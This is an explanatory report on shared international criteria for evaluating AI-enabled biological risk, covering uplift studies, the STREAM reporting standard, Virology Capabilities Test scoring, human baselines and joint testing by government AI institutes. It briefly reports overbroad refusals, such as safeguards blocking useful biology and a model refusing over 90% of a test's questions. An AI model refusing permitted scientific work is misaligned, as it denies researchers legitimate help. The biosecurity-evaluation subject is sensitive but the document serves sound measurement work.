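# Shared criteria for evaluating AI-enabled biological risk across countries

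## What is evaluated, and what countries could share

AI-enabled biological risk is the possibility that an AI system helps someone cause harm by biological means, such as making or spreading a dangerous pathogen. AI developers, government institutes and independent testers evaluate how much help such systems can give, and developers use the results when deciding whether to strengthen safeguards, restrict access or change a release. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit organisation, points out that findings from one setting may inform decisions in another even where the methods and reporting differ. A ministry in one country may therefore rely on a result that a company produced in another, under conditions the ministry would not have chosen and may not know. How much of the evaluation work countries need to have in common depends on what the results measure.

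### Two kinds of AI system

General-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, are trained on broad data and can do many kinds of tasks. Biological AI models are trained mainly on biological data, such as protein or gene sequences, and do narrower work in the life sciences. Their uses range from predicting protein structures to designing new molecules, according to the British AI Security Institute's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026).

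General-purpose models and biological AI models raise somewhat different concerns. A general-purpose model can explain, plan and troubleshoot in plain language, so the usual concern is that it could help a person with little training get further than they otherwise would. A biological AI model is of little use to someone who cannot interpret its output, so the usual concern is that it could enable a trained person to design something new. In both cases, the same abilities also serve vaccine research and ordinary biology.

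Access differs too. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports an analysis that found 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools across 76 countries, with almost as many released in 2023 and 2024 as in the four years before. The analysts examined 57 of the most advanced tools closely, and 61.5% of those they classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source. Anyone anywhere can download these tools, so no single government controls access to them.

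The distinction between the two kinds is also becoming less clear. AI agents, general-purpose models set up to carry out many steps with software tools, can operate a biological AI model on a user's behalf. According to *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, the combination may create risks that neither technology presents to the same degree alone. The AI Security Institute set out to test whether agents can also rebuild tools whose makers withheld them. If they can, keeping a tool private offers less protection than it seems to.

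### Kinds of evaluation

Three kinds of study often go under the one name "evaluation". NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* separates them by what they test:

- A capability evaluation tests how well a specified AI system performs specified tasks. A high score is evidence that the system can do those tasks. A low score is harder to read, since it counts against the ability only if the test was sensitive to it and the testers made a serious effort to get the system's best performance (the field calls this effort elicitation).
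- A safeguard evaluation tests whether controls on a system, such as refusals or filters, prevent or limit harmful help. Good safeguards do not show that the model underneath lacks the ability.
- An uplift study compares what people achieve with and without access to an AI system. Its meaning depends on who the people are, what they try to do and whether there are enough of them to reveal a difference.

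The Frontier Model Forum had sorted the same material differently in December 2024, by method and by domain. Its taxonomy has three methods. Benchmarks are fixed sets of questions or tasks that testers can easily repeat on many models. In red-team exercises, people probe a system interactively, as an attacker might. Controlled studies compare groups of people, usually assigned at random, and are the normal design for measuring uplift. The four domains are general scientific knowledge, scientific reasoning, hazardous biological knowledge, and the automation of research processes. Safeguard evaluations span the domains because testers run them after protections are in place, whereas they run many of the other evaluations on a trained model that has no protections yet.

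Evaluations that use the same method can measure different things. A benchmark can measure what a model knows or how often it refuses to share that knowledge, and a model that refuses everything would fail the first test and pass the second. Refusing everything is not a success, however. *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark of refusals, starts from the problem that safeguards which block broad categories of biology also block useful science. The Forum's taxonomy covers only language models. Biological AI models need other tests because, for example, a program that predicts protein structures cannot answer a question about troubleshooting.

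A risk assessment is a judgement of how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. It may draw on evaluations, scientific literature and expert opinion. In 2024 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, suggested that risk assessments of biological AI models could inform later evaluations, but it was unsure whether running those evaluations would be wise. Evaluations take considerable money and skill, and people could learn a dangerous step from a task built to test for it.

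### Three answers about one generation of models

The NTI document says of all three kinds of study that "none of these evaluations directly measure biological risk." Two uplift studies published in February 2026, both using models from around mid-2025, show why.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve at a computer, some with access to language models and some with only the internet. Those with the models were 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87) and beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had an expert comparison. The models alone often did better than the novices using them.

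Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 novices eight weeks in a real laboratory to attempt tasks that together model a virology workflow. Four of the 77 people with language models completed the core sequence of tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The difference was not significant, but this is weak evidence that language models have no effect, because so few people finished in either group. The ratio between the two success rates could plausibly be anywhere from 0.24 to 2.62. The group with language models was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked.

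The models alone looked expert, novices working at a computer looked much stronger with them, and novices working in a laboratory looked about the same with or without them. These findings are consistent with each other, but none of them measures risk on its own. Inferring a risk from any of them requires a threat model, which states who might cause harm, by what path and under what conditions, and evidence that the measured ability removes an obstacle on that path. The computer study matters a good deal if the obstacle is knowledge, but less if it is laboratory skill or access to materials. The laboratory trial does not settle the question either, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and the materials.

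Even the interpretation of the laboratory trial has since changed. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examines the participants' transcripts and notebooks for one task. The original coding credited 56 people in the language-model group with choosing suitable materials, and only 12 of them succeeded, which made lack of manual skill look like the main barrier. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used a workable plan. The success rate at the hands-on stage could therefore be as high as 41%, and bad advice from the models explains part of the failure. Models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) goes further and argues that inexperience in the laboratory is a weak safeguard. A government that treated the trial as a lasting measure of safety would have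 been wrong within the year.

### Five things to share

Suppose a government institute in country A tests a general-purpose AI model on 100 questions about solving laboratory problems. The model gets 70 right, and specialists get 45. Country B hears of the result. The two countries could have any of five things in common.

- Vocabulary. Officials in B understand "specialist" or "without safeguards" as the institute in A meant it. This is the cheapest thing to share, though it is less simple than it looks: Chin, Raho and colleagues (2026), in *Interoperability in AI Safety Governance*, a United Nations University report, note that a term like "security" has no universal definition and that its reading varies with legal and cultural context.
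- Reporting. The institute in A publishes the same items of information that one in B would: which version of the model, with what settings and tools, who scored the answers and how. Small omissions matter here. NTI gives the case of a model that testers run at "high" instead of "max" reasoning effort, a setting that can change the score and that reports sometimes leave out.
- Evaluation procedure. Both institutes put the same questions, in the same way, and compare the score with the same kind of specialist.
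- Thresholds. Both countries hold that, say, 60 correct answers should trigger extra safeguards.
- Decisions. Both do the same thing once a model passes the threshold, whether that is limiting access, adding monitoring or holding back the release.

Countries need not agree on these in order. A and B could agree on a threshold of 60 without agreeing on the questions, and then the country with the harder questions would have the laxer rule, even though the two laws have the same wording. They could also share everything down to the threshold and still decide differently, because B has reason to think that lack of knowledge is not what holds back likely attackers there. When two governments disagree about a model, the cause may be how they interpret the evidence, which threat model they have in mind, or how much they require before they act. Better reporting helps governments interpret the evidence,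 but it only reveals differences in the other two.

GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, an October 2026 report from a research organisation on AI governance, finds that evaluations are currently hard to compare across developers because methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from June 2026, says there is also no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work. It adds that a single verdict per model can mislead, because a developer may offer the same model with different safeguards to different customers.

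### Harmonization, interoperability and mutual acceptance

Three words describe how countries might fit their systems together, and the imagined score of 70 comes out differently under each.

Under harmonization, A and B adopt the same rules or procedures. Both laws use the same 100 questions and the same threshold of 60, so a score of 70 has the same consequence in both places. A weaker form sets only a common minimum, under which both must act at 60 but B may choose to act at 50.

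With interoperability, countries can use each other's results even though their rules differ. B's law might use no score and instead require officials to determine whether a model would let an untrained person complete a step they could not otherwise manage. Because A's report gives the settings, the questions and the comparison group, officials in B can see that it answers part of their question and order an uplift study for the rest.

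Under mutual acceptance, A and B agree in advance on what counts as a proper test and how to check that an institute carries it out properly. B must then treat A's score of 70 as if its own institute had produced it, without repeating the test. B can still decide that 70 is not a concern. Chemical regulators already work this way. The arrangement is a hybrid because it requires a harmonized test procedure but lets each country make its own decision. It is narrower than mutual recognition, under which B may accept A's approval of a product and not only the data behind it.

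Official documents use these words more loosely. Chin and colleagues describe legal interoperability as a "third way" between fragmentation and harmonisation, but then list harmonisation among its mechanisms. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, says that interoperability does not require identical rules, but counts both harmonisation and mutual recognition as ways to achieve it. A government that promises "interoperable" AI rules has therefore promised little until it says which of the five things it means to share. *International Regulatory Co-operation*, a 2013 survey by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, had already noted a shift in regulation generally from complete harmonisation to more flexible options.

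### What "national context" can mean

People who want shared criteria to allow for local differences usually cite national context, but only some of what that term covers changes the danger itself.

Laboratory and health capacity differ between countries. Advice from an AI system is easier to put into practice where trained people and equipment are plentiful, and an outbreak spreads further if surveillance and hospitals are weak. A model with the same score can therefore pose different risks in two countries. It is not obvious which country faces the greater risk, because one with few laboratories may also have a fragile health system.

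Language can also change the risk, if a system gives better help in one language than another, or if its safeguards catch a harmful request in English but miss it in Bengali. Translation can distort the measurement too, because a translated test may be harder or easier than the original.

A country's tolerance of risk changes only how it responds to the danger. Two governments may agree on what a model can do and how likely misuse is, but differ over how much useful research they will give up to make misuse less likely. The skill and authority to test models also affect only the response. A country without an evaluation institute faces the same danger but knows less about it, and its regulator may have no power to demand access to a model.

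Laws mostly govern the response to risk by setting who must test and what happens afterward. These rules vary by jurisdiction. The European Union ties some duties to the computing power used to train a model, while China sorts applications into five tiers of risk, as *An Early Warning of Emerging Biosecurity Risks in Frontier LLMs* (2026) describes. But a law that makes dangerous materials harder to buy lowers the risk itself, because it restores an obstacle to causing harm.

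A country's appeal to its own context is strongest when that context changes the risk, and the threat model should then include the change. Countries can also legitimately differ in how much risk they tolerate, which is a reason to set different thresholds but not to use different tests.

### The case for each side

Countries have reason to share standards because epidemics cross borders. OECD's *Why does international regulatory co-operation matter and what is it?*, which covers regulation in general rather than AI, lists pandemics among the problems where countries acting alone may fail outright. It gives the example of smallpox, which travellers kept bringing back despite national vaccination until a co-ordinated global programme ended the disease. A country that evaluates AI models carefully gains little if its neighbour approves a model without such care and that model contributes to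 an outbreak there.

Separate national evaluations also duplicate work. A trial like that of Hong and colleagues takes months and well over a hundred participants, and few countries could repeat it for each new model. The OECD observes that regulators find it increasingly hard to afford the expertise they need, and that firms facing divergent rules pay to learn them, adapt to them, and prove compliance to each authority separately. Where rules differ, developers may also choose the laxest country, which economists call regulatory arbitrage. It is unclear how many AI developers would move for this reason, but one that releases its models openly would be enough to undermine stricter rules elsewhere, because a model published in the most permissive country is available in all the others.

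The first argument for local adaptation is that a common test may not suit every country's conditions. Hong and colleagues recruited their participants around Boston, four-fifths of them undergraduates, required enough English to follow written protocols, and gave them a fully equipped laboratory. This design suited their question, but it is unclear what the results show about people who work in another language with unreliable equipment. The OECD lists drawbacks of co-operation that include rigidity and departure from the rule that would suit a country best. Rigidity is a serious problem in a field where a year of progress can overturn a finding. A common test would also spread its flaws to every country that used it. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, warn that inadequate benchmarks may create a false sense of security. If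 every country used the same inadequate benchmark, none would have results from a different one to check it against.

Limited capacity is a reason for countries to adapt standards locally as well as to pool resources. Many governments could adopt a standard that requires expensive trials on paper but not carry it out. Sovereignty is another reason for local adaptation. The OECD finds that co-operation is easier between economies of unequal size, where it is clear who makes the rules and who follows them. For a smaller country, a "common" threshold may in practice be a larger country's judgement about how much danger to accept in return for scientific progress, made without any say from the smaller country's citizens.

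The evaluation of AI systems for biological risk meets only some of the conditions that the OECD says favour co-operation. Pandemic risk is a shared danger, which is one of those conditions. Another is settled science and shared methods, as in chemical testing, and this field does not yet have them. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a scholar of biological weapons, made a similar point in Axios' *AI biosecurity concerns prompt call for national rules* (2024), saying that people need to understand better what biological AI models can do before regulating them. In the same article, Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, wanted the leading countries to set up their own systems and eventually aim for international harmonization. For the interim, the OECD's *Best Practice Principles on International Regulatory Co-operation* offers the modest rule that a country may depart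 from an international instrument but should write down why.

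## A reporting standard for chemical and biological test results

After vocabulary, a reporting standard is the easiest thing for countries to share, because a developer can describe a test fully without anyone agreeing on which test to use or which score is too high. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, August 2025) proposes such a standard for chemical and biological benchmarks in model reports, the documents (also called model cards or system cards) that companies publish alongside new models.

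Seven of the eight authors worked at GovAI, Stanford University, METR (an American organisation that evaluates AI models) or SecureBio (an American biosecurity non-profit that builds many of the tests in question). The team started from a checklist that one member had used the year before to analyse companies' test reports. The three lead authors expanded it separately and merged the results, and 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies commented on the drafts. The team also had five people score two recent model reports with a near-final version to see whether different readers would reach the same verdicts, then reworded the criteria in response.

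### What a complete report contains

STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups.

- Threat relevance. Developers name the threat model that a test informs, state which scores would be strong evidence for or against a dangerous ability, and show a sample question. In one invented example, a developer registers in advance that a score below 60%, the level of science undergraduates, would rule out expert-level troubleshooting. A higher score would only call for more testing.
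- Test construction and grading. Readers learn how many questions there were, what form the answers took, who wrote the answer key and who graded. If an AI model did the grading, they need to know which one, since automated graders have favoured models from their own family.
- Elicitation. This group covers the exact version of the model, the active safeguards, and the prompts, tools and computing limits. Without these details readers cannot interpret a low score.
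- Performance. Developers give the average or the best result, with a margin of uncertainty and the number of runs. The best result matters because a single dangerous answer may be enough to do harm.
- Baseline. If people took the test too, developers state who they were, how they were recruited, and what time, tools and pay they had. Poorly motivated experts score low and make a model look more dangerous than it is.
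- Interpretation. Developers explain what they concluded, what result would have changed their minds, how long staff had to consider the results before release, and whether anyone disagreed.

A report scores one point, half a point or zero on each criterion. It gets half a point if it includes everything in a stated minimum, such as the number and qualifications of the human participants, and a full point if it also includes most of the further detail, such as how the developer recruited them. Some criteria are alternatives, so no single test is scored on all 28. Information counts only if it appears in the model report itself, even if the benchmark's original paper contains it. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it gets full marks on every criterion.

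A developer could run a badly designed test, disclose every flaw and still get full marks. The paper accepts this because outsiders could then see the flaws, and it warns against using the score to judge whether a model is safe. The standard's first version leaves out red-team exercises and uplift trials, which need further criteria.

### Three reports from 2025 and their successors

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, who helped write STREAM, soon used it to score the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (October 2025). All three reports appeared before the standard, so the scores reflect the companies' existing reporting habits rather than compliance with STREAM. For most tests, two analysts scored the reports separately and then settled their differences with the third. The companies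 could dispute the results before publication.

The o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for a test on laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long questions about biological risk. The best-documented test in the Claude 4 report met 11 of 23, and the tests in the Gemini report met 5 of 19. Google was the only company to give confidence intervals and the only one to leave out human scores. When Reed and colleagues took the best treatment of each criterion from any of the three reports, they counted 16 of 23 as at least partly met, including eight fully met. Much of the shortfall would disappear if each company copied the others' best practice.

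All three companies failed to meet the same seven criteria. None gave a sample question, fully described its elicitation, or stated which results would have changed its conclusion. Anthropic, for example, reported a private test of 33 questions on bioweapons knowledge. Without a sample question, readers could not tell whether the model had to recall facts or make plans, and these abilities raise very different levels of concern.

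Some reports from 2026 do better on particular points. In its report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic sorted the automated biology tests by threat model, which links them to threats as STREAM's first criterion requires. Anthropic concluded that a later model, Claude Mythos 5, did not cross the company's threshold for help with novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models," the kind of doubt that STREAM requires developers to disclose. Outsiders can also use what companies publish. In MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, which concerns Claude Mythos 5.1, the reviewers traced the newest automated test they knew of for that threshold to Anthropic's May 2026 report on a different model.

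xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (August 2026) reports results from the final deployed version unless otherwise noted, and several headings give the answer format. But it covers seven biology and chemistry tests in three pages, which leaves little room for the detail that STREAM requires. Finding out whether reports have improved overall would require repeating the 2025 scoring.

Safeguards have made results harder to report. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that independent testers found that Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, refused some test prompts or passed them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. A score reported for one model may therefore include another model's answers. STREAM encourages developers to count refusals, but that count may miss questions that another model answered.

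Across AI as a whole, reporting remains thin. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 published results on 5,816 models. In 96.5% of cases, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold about half the time. Reuel and colleagues doubt that another reporting form would help, because developers have seldom adopted forms they must fill in by hand. Their system gathers the information automatically and shows what is missing without giving grades. It can only gather what someone has published, so it complements a standard like STREAM rather than replacing it.

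### One benchmark, several scores

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) shows how missing details can mislead. SecureBio designed it to measure practical knowledge of laboratory virology, especially the ability to work out why experiments fail. Its 322 questions, some with images, cover methods that could serve both research and misuse, and exclude openly hazardous material. SecureBio described the test in its April 2026 assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

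The VCT is the field's closest thing to a common measure. TakeoverBench's score-tracking page, *Biological weapons development*, quotes Anthropic's description of the test as "shared across major labs via the Frontier Model Forum," but companies have run it in different ways.

OpenAI gave o3 a version of the test in which each question has one correct option. Both o3 and an earlier model, o1, scored 59%, which suggests no progress. SecureBio recommends a harder format, in which the model must select every correct option, and its own tests in that format showed a clear gain.

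| Model | One correct option | All correct options |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 59% | 35% |
| o3 | 59% | 44% |
| GPT-5.5 (pre-release) | no score | 52.0% |

Guessing could explain part of the difference between the columns. On a question with five options, a blind guess succeeds 20% of the time if exactly one option is right, but only about 3% of the time if any combination may be right, because there are then 31 possible answers. Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier version may also have been saturated, meaning that both models had reached the highest score it could usefully measure. OpenAI disclosed the format it used, and SecureBio published its recommendation only afterward. But an official who compared OpenAI's 59% for o3 with SecureBio's 52.0% for GPT-5.5 would conclude that the newer model knows less virology, even though it scores eight points higher than o3 when both are tested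 in the same format.

Other differences in the test or its settings could just as easily make a comparison misleading. OpenAI and Google used an early version of the test with slightly different questions. SecureBio also reports scores on a subset without images, and xAI lists a "Biosecurity VCT" beside the ordinary one, so the name "VCT" alone does not show which test was used. For GPT-5.5, SecureBio used a very high reasoning setting and ran the questions at least ten times, with OpenAI's biological content filter switched off.

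Refusals can matter even more than these settings. GPT-5.5 refused nothing on the VCT, but Claude Opus 4 refused over 90% of the questions on a related SecureBio test about human pathogens. It still outscored GPT-5.5 on that test, because SecureBio counted only the questions each model answered. If refusals had been marked as wrong, Claude Opus 4 would have scored less than 10%. Excluding refusals gives a better idea of what a model knows, while marking them as wrong gives a better idea of what an ordinary user could get from it.

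Even the margin of error can mean two things. SecureBio gives GPT-5.5's score as 52.0% plus or minus 0.3, a margin so narrow that it can only describe how much the score varies when the same questions are repeated. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post by Canadian government evaluators for the AAIMES Network, an international network of government AI institutes, instead recommends reporting the range of scores expected from a different set of similar questions. For 52% on 322 questions, the standard formula gives about 5.5 points either way. A comparison of two models on the same questions can be more precise than that, but a claim about virology in general needs the wider margin.

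Comparisons with human experts are also complicated, partly because experts often answer only some of the questions, while the models answer all of them. SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 beat every expert who had taken the VCT, which only Gemini 3.1 Pro had done before. When Reed and colleagues added the missing human scores to Google's chart for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly level on the other three. For the VCT, however, they disclose that the experts had taken the harder format and the model the easier one, which favours the model.

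### Who counts as an expert

Better reporting would expose such mismatches, but it would not fix a weak human baseline. The position paper *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (Wei, Paskov and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 115 of these comparisons and concluded that existing methods are neither rigorous nor well documented enough to support claims that a model outperforms people.

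*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) treats a precisely specified human baseline as a requirement for any good test of this kind, because the concern is how much a model adds to what people can already do. The benchmark gives AI agents three tasks that combine biology with programming, such as writing instructions for a laboratory robot. The human baseline came from experts with a doctorate in a relevant field or equivalent experience, and at least two years of programming in Python. They had up to five hours per task, earned $200 for each one they finished and could not use AI. The baseline includes results from nine to thirteen people per task, with 175 hours of work in total.

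The experts averaged 0.33, 0.22 and 0.20 out of 1 on the three tasks. On every task, the models that answered beat the median expert. Liu and colleagues say the experts may have done badly because the benchmark required them to write a script, whereas biologists normally design DNA fragments by hand or with dedicated software. Several experts lost marks through coding errors. The baseline therefore partly measures the experts' programming skill.

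Percentiles alone can also exaggerate the difference between models when the expert group is small. On the DNA design task, the Chinese models Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5 scored 0.76 and 0.75, but placed at the 92nd and 58th percentiles against twelve experts.

Liu and colleagues add that there is no consensus on who counts as an expert. Suppose two countries require extra safeguards once a model "exceeds expert performance." If one recruits biologists who can program and the other recruits senior virologists who cannot, the same model could exceed the threshold in one country but not the other.

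### Questions that no longer tell models apart

Benchmarks also become less informative over time. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* reports that benchmarks with public questions and methods have saturated quickly. Once leading models all score near the top, small differences between them mean little, even if the scores are reported accurately.

RAND, an American research organisation, has examined what such benchmarks can still reveal. In August 2026 Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, applied item response theory, a method best known from educational testing. A percentage score treats all questions as equal. Item response theory instead estimates how difficult each question is and how sharply it separates strong candidates from weak ones, and places the candidates' ability on the same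 scale as the difficulty. In a common version, the chance of a correct answer is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the candidate's ability, b the question's difficulty and a its power to separate candidates. If ability equals difficulty, the chance is one half, and the answer tells the tester most. If ability is far above difficulty, the candidate will almost certainly be right, and the tester learns almost nothing.

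On a test of 100 questions, every leading model might answer the same 80 correctly. If one model scores 90 and its successor 95, the score on the 20 questions that still separate models has risen from 10 to 15, a proportionally much larger gain than on the full test.

Ellison and colleagues found something similar in the biology benchmarks. Many tasks are no longer informative, but some still distinguish between models, and recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks that researchers believe are relevant to real-world risk. A government that looked only at total scores could therefore miss the progress that matters most. STREAM requires summary statistics for each test but not results by difficulty, so readers could miss this progress even in a fully compliant report.

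The method identifies the tasks that distinguish one model from another, but it cannot establish that those tasks matter to an attacker. In its *2025 in Review*, SecureBio, which built the VCT, calls it an open question how benchmark performance translates into changes in real-world risk.

A model can outscore every expert in a test's human baseline and still get many questions wrong. GPT-5.5 gets almost half of the VCT wrong, so the test can still measure improvement, but no expert who took it scored higher than the model. STREAM lets developers omit a human baseline if models have already far surpassed people, provided that they offer another point of comparison, which will often be an earlier model. McCaslin and colleagues warn of a ratchet, in which each model looks only slightly more capable than the last while the absolute level of capability becomes alarming.

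### What to publish and what to hold back

Developers have two good reasons to keep test material private. Some questions are dangerous in themselves, and even harmless ones lose their value once public because later models may train on them and score well from having seen the test, a problem researchers call contamination.

Outsiders cannot check a private test for errors or judge whether it measures anything relevant. Epoch AI finds the methods and results of most other biological risk evaluations very opaque, and doubts that concern about dangerous information fully explains the opacity.

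The Canadian guidance makes openness the default and lists exceptions. Evaluators should always disclose the purpose of a test, the method, the model and its settings, the limits of the results and any conflict of interest. They should withhold dangerous datasets, techniques for defeating safeguards and enough of the test questions to prevent contamination. The AAIMES Network post recommends withholding a large share of the questions, because developers can use published ones to generate similar questions for training.

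How much to disclose also depends on the audience. The public should get enough to understand a result, while governments and other trusted bodies can receive sensitive details under controls. Developers may need the full findings so that they can fix any weaknesses. If a dataset must stay secret, evaluators can still describe how they built and checked it, and perhaps publish artificial examples.

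STREAM lets a developer leave out secret details without losing marks if it shows them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and prints that body's attestation in the report. In sample questions, the developer can black out sensitive parts, such as a pathogen's name, and leave enough to show how hard the question is. Reed and colleagues point out that publishing one example carries far less risk of contamination than publishing a whole benchmark, so secrecy is a weak reason for giving none. For ABC-Bench, Liu and colleagues withheld the prompt for the task with the clearest potential for misuse, but published what the task measures, how they scored it and how each model did.

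These compromises work best among parties that already trust each other. A country outside the trusted group gets only the public version and must rely on others' assurances about the rest.

### Developers outside the United States and Britain

STREAM was written mainly by people at American and British institutions, and its 23 outside experts were chosen for their knowledge of the subject, not to represent different countries. This shows in the worked examples, where one threat model refers to an American list of dangerous agents and 13 of the 15 experts in an imagined baseline are based in the United States. In another example, a developer has no human baseline because American export rules would make it hard to recruit foreigners.

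Most of the standard would still suit developers in other countries. A company in China or India can state how many questions it used and who graded them without accepting an American view of how much risk is tolerable. Under STREAM, a smaller developer that cannot afford a panel of experts can instead show that its model scores below a more capable one.

Attestation is harder to use across countries. A developer in a country without an AI institute may have no suitable body at home, and would have to show sensitive details to a foreign one. A Chinese company may be unwilling to show them to an American institute, and American readers may not trust a Chinese institute's statement. STREAM does not settle what makes an attesting body competent or independent, and this could matter more than any of the scores when countries do not trust each other.

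The standard also has no criterion, among its 28, that requires developers to state the language of the test, although the Canadian post lists language among the things to disclose. A report could earn full marks and still leave an official in Jakarta unsure whether the results apply to answers in Indonesian.

There is little evidence yet of how developers elsewhere would fare. Reed and colleagues considered only companies that had promised to test for chemical and biological risk, and found that some others had published too little to score. Outside testers can fill part of the gap when a model's weights are public, as Liu and colleagues did for Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5. But only the developer can explain what it concluded from the results and what would have changed its decision. The international reporting template planned by a working group of Chinese, European, British and American evaluators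 will need developers' cooperation to include that explanation.

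## Joint testing by government AI institutes

Even when an evaluator fully reports how they ran a test, a second evaluator who runs the same test may get a different score. Government institutes have studied why through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the AAIMES Network), for which Canadian evaluators wrote their guidance on disclosure. The Network has published three joint testing exercises. None of them tested biological risk, but they provide evidence of how consistent a shared test's results are across evaluators and languages.

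### Who belongs to the Network

The network's members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It started in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members removed "safety" from its name, shifted its focus to the science of measurement and made the United Kingdom its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

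Members have different reasons for taking part. The British government hopes that trust in AI will encourage people to adopt it. The American institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of NIST, the country's standards agency. It wants technical practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence," according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026).

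These differences have not stopped joint testing, because members never promised to make the same decisions. In the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Joint Statement on Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems* (2024), they agreed that risk assessments should, among other things, be transparent, reproducible and useful for choosing safeguards. Each member could still adapt its assessments and weigh risks against benefits in its own way. The Network therefore works on vocabulary, reporting and evaluation procedures, and leaves thresholds and decisions to governments.

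Neither China nor India has a member institute in the Network. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) reports that the Network left China out when it began. Members can still test Chinese models whose weights are public, but Chinese evaluators had no part in designing the procedures and so have less reason to accept the results. They cooperate with Western evaluators in a separate working group. The Network has tested models in Telugu and Hindi despite India's absence.

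| Exercise | Models | Languages | What it tested | Leaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 (pilot) | Llama 3.1 405B | 14, in one of three tests | School mathematics, reading comprehension, general knowledge | United States, Britain, Singapore |
| February 2025 | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 27B | 10 | Safeguards against five kinds of harm; cybersecurity skills | Singapore, Japan, Britain |
| July 2025 | Four unnamed models | 9 | Fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cybersecurity skills in AI agents | Singapore, Britain |

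Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, looked for later exercises up to October 2026 and found none.

### One test, three scores

In the pilot, American, British and Singaporean evaluators gave the same school mathematics problems to Llama 3.1 405B, a general-purpose AI model with public weights. All three showed the model eight worked examples first, and the Americans and Singaporeans used identical ones. The model's scores still differed, at 96.4% in the American test, 94.8% in the British and 89.9% in the Singaporean, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*.

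The evaluators then exchanged their code and read the model's answers together. They traced the differences to the software that extracted the final answer from the model's text and to limits on the length of the model's reasoning. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%. Without the exchange, an outsider might have concluded that the institutes had tested different versions of the model.

The three countries' scores differed more on a reading test, and this time no correction was needed. The test included questions that the text did not answer, to see whether the model would make up an answer. The British evaluators gave basic instructions and got a score of 73.3. Singapore added four examples and got 77.5. The Americans told the model to reason step by step, spent extra time refining their instructions for this test, and got 82.7. If each country had required extra safeguards at a score of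 80, only the Americans would have had to add them.

The members knew that the mathematics and reading tests were probably saturated, but they wanted to study the process of joint testing more than the model. They applied what they had learned to the cybersecurity part of the February 2025 exercise, for which evaluators agreed on prompts and software beforehand. This saved time in comparing results, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025).

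### What should stay the same

In February 2026 the members published eight points of agreement in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, a post by the UK AI Security Institute. Most are good scientific habits. Evaluators should decide what they want to learn before they test, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat them, check for errors, state their uncertainty and report each evaluation separately. They should also make the main findings clear to non-specialists, match test conditions to the purpose of the evaluation, and consider different languages and cultures.

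The members also listed five open questions, including what to keep secret and how to test complete AI systems rather than only the models inside them. The most important question for biology is whether evaluators should use "risk models" (much the same as threat models), because an evaluation of biological risk, unlike an arithmetic test, needs one.

In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published its first best-practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. It advises independent evaluators who run existing tests and use software to grade the answers. Much of it builds on NIST AI 800-2, an American draft on automated benchmarks that CAISI released for public comment in early 2026. The Network's members took three design principles from that draft: results should be comparable, tests should resemble real use as far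 as practical, and evaluators should weigh thoroughness against cost.

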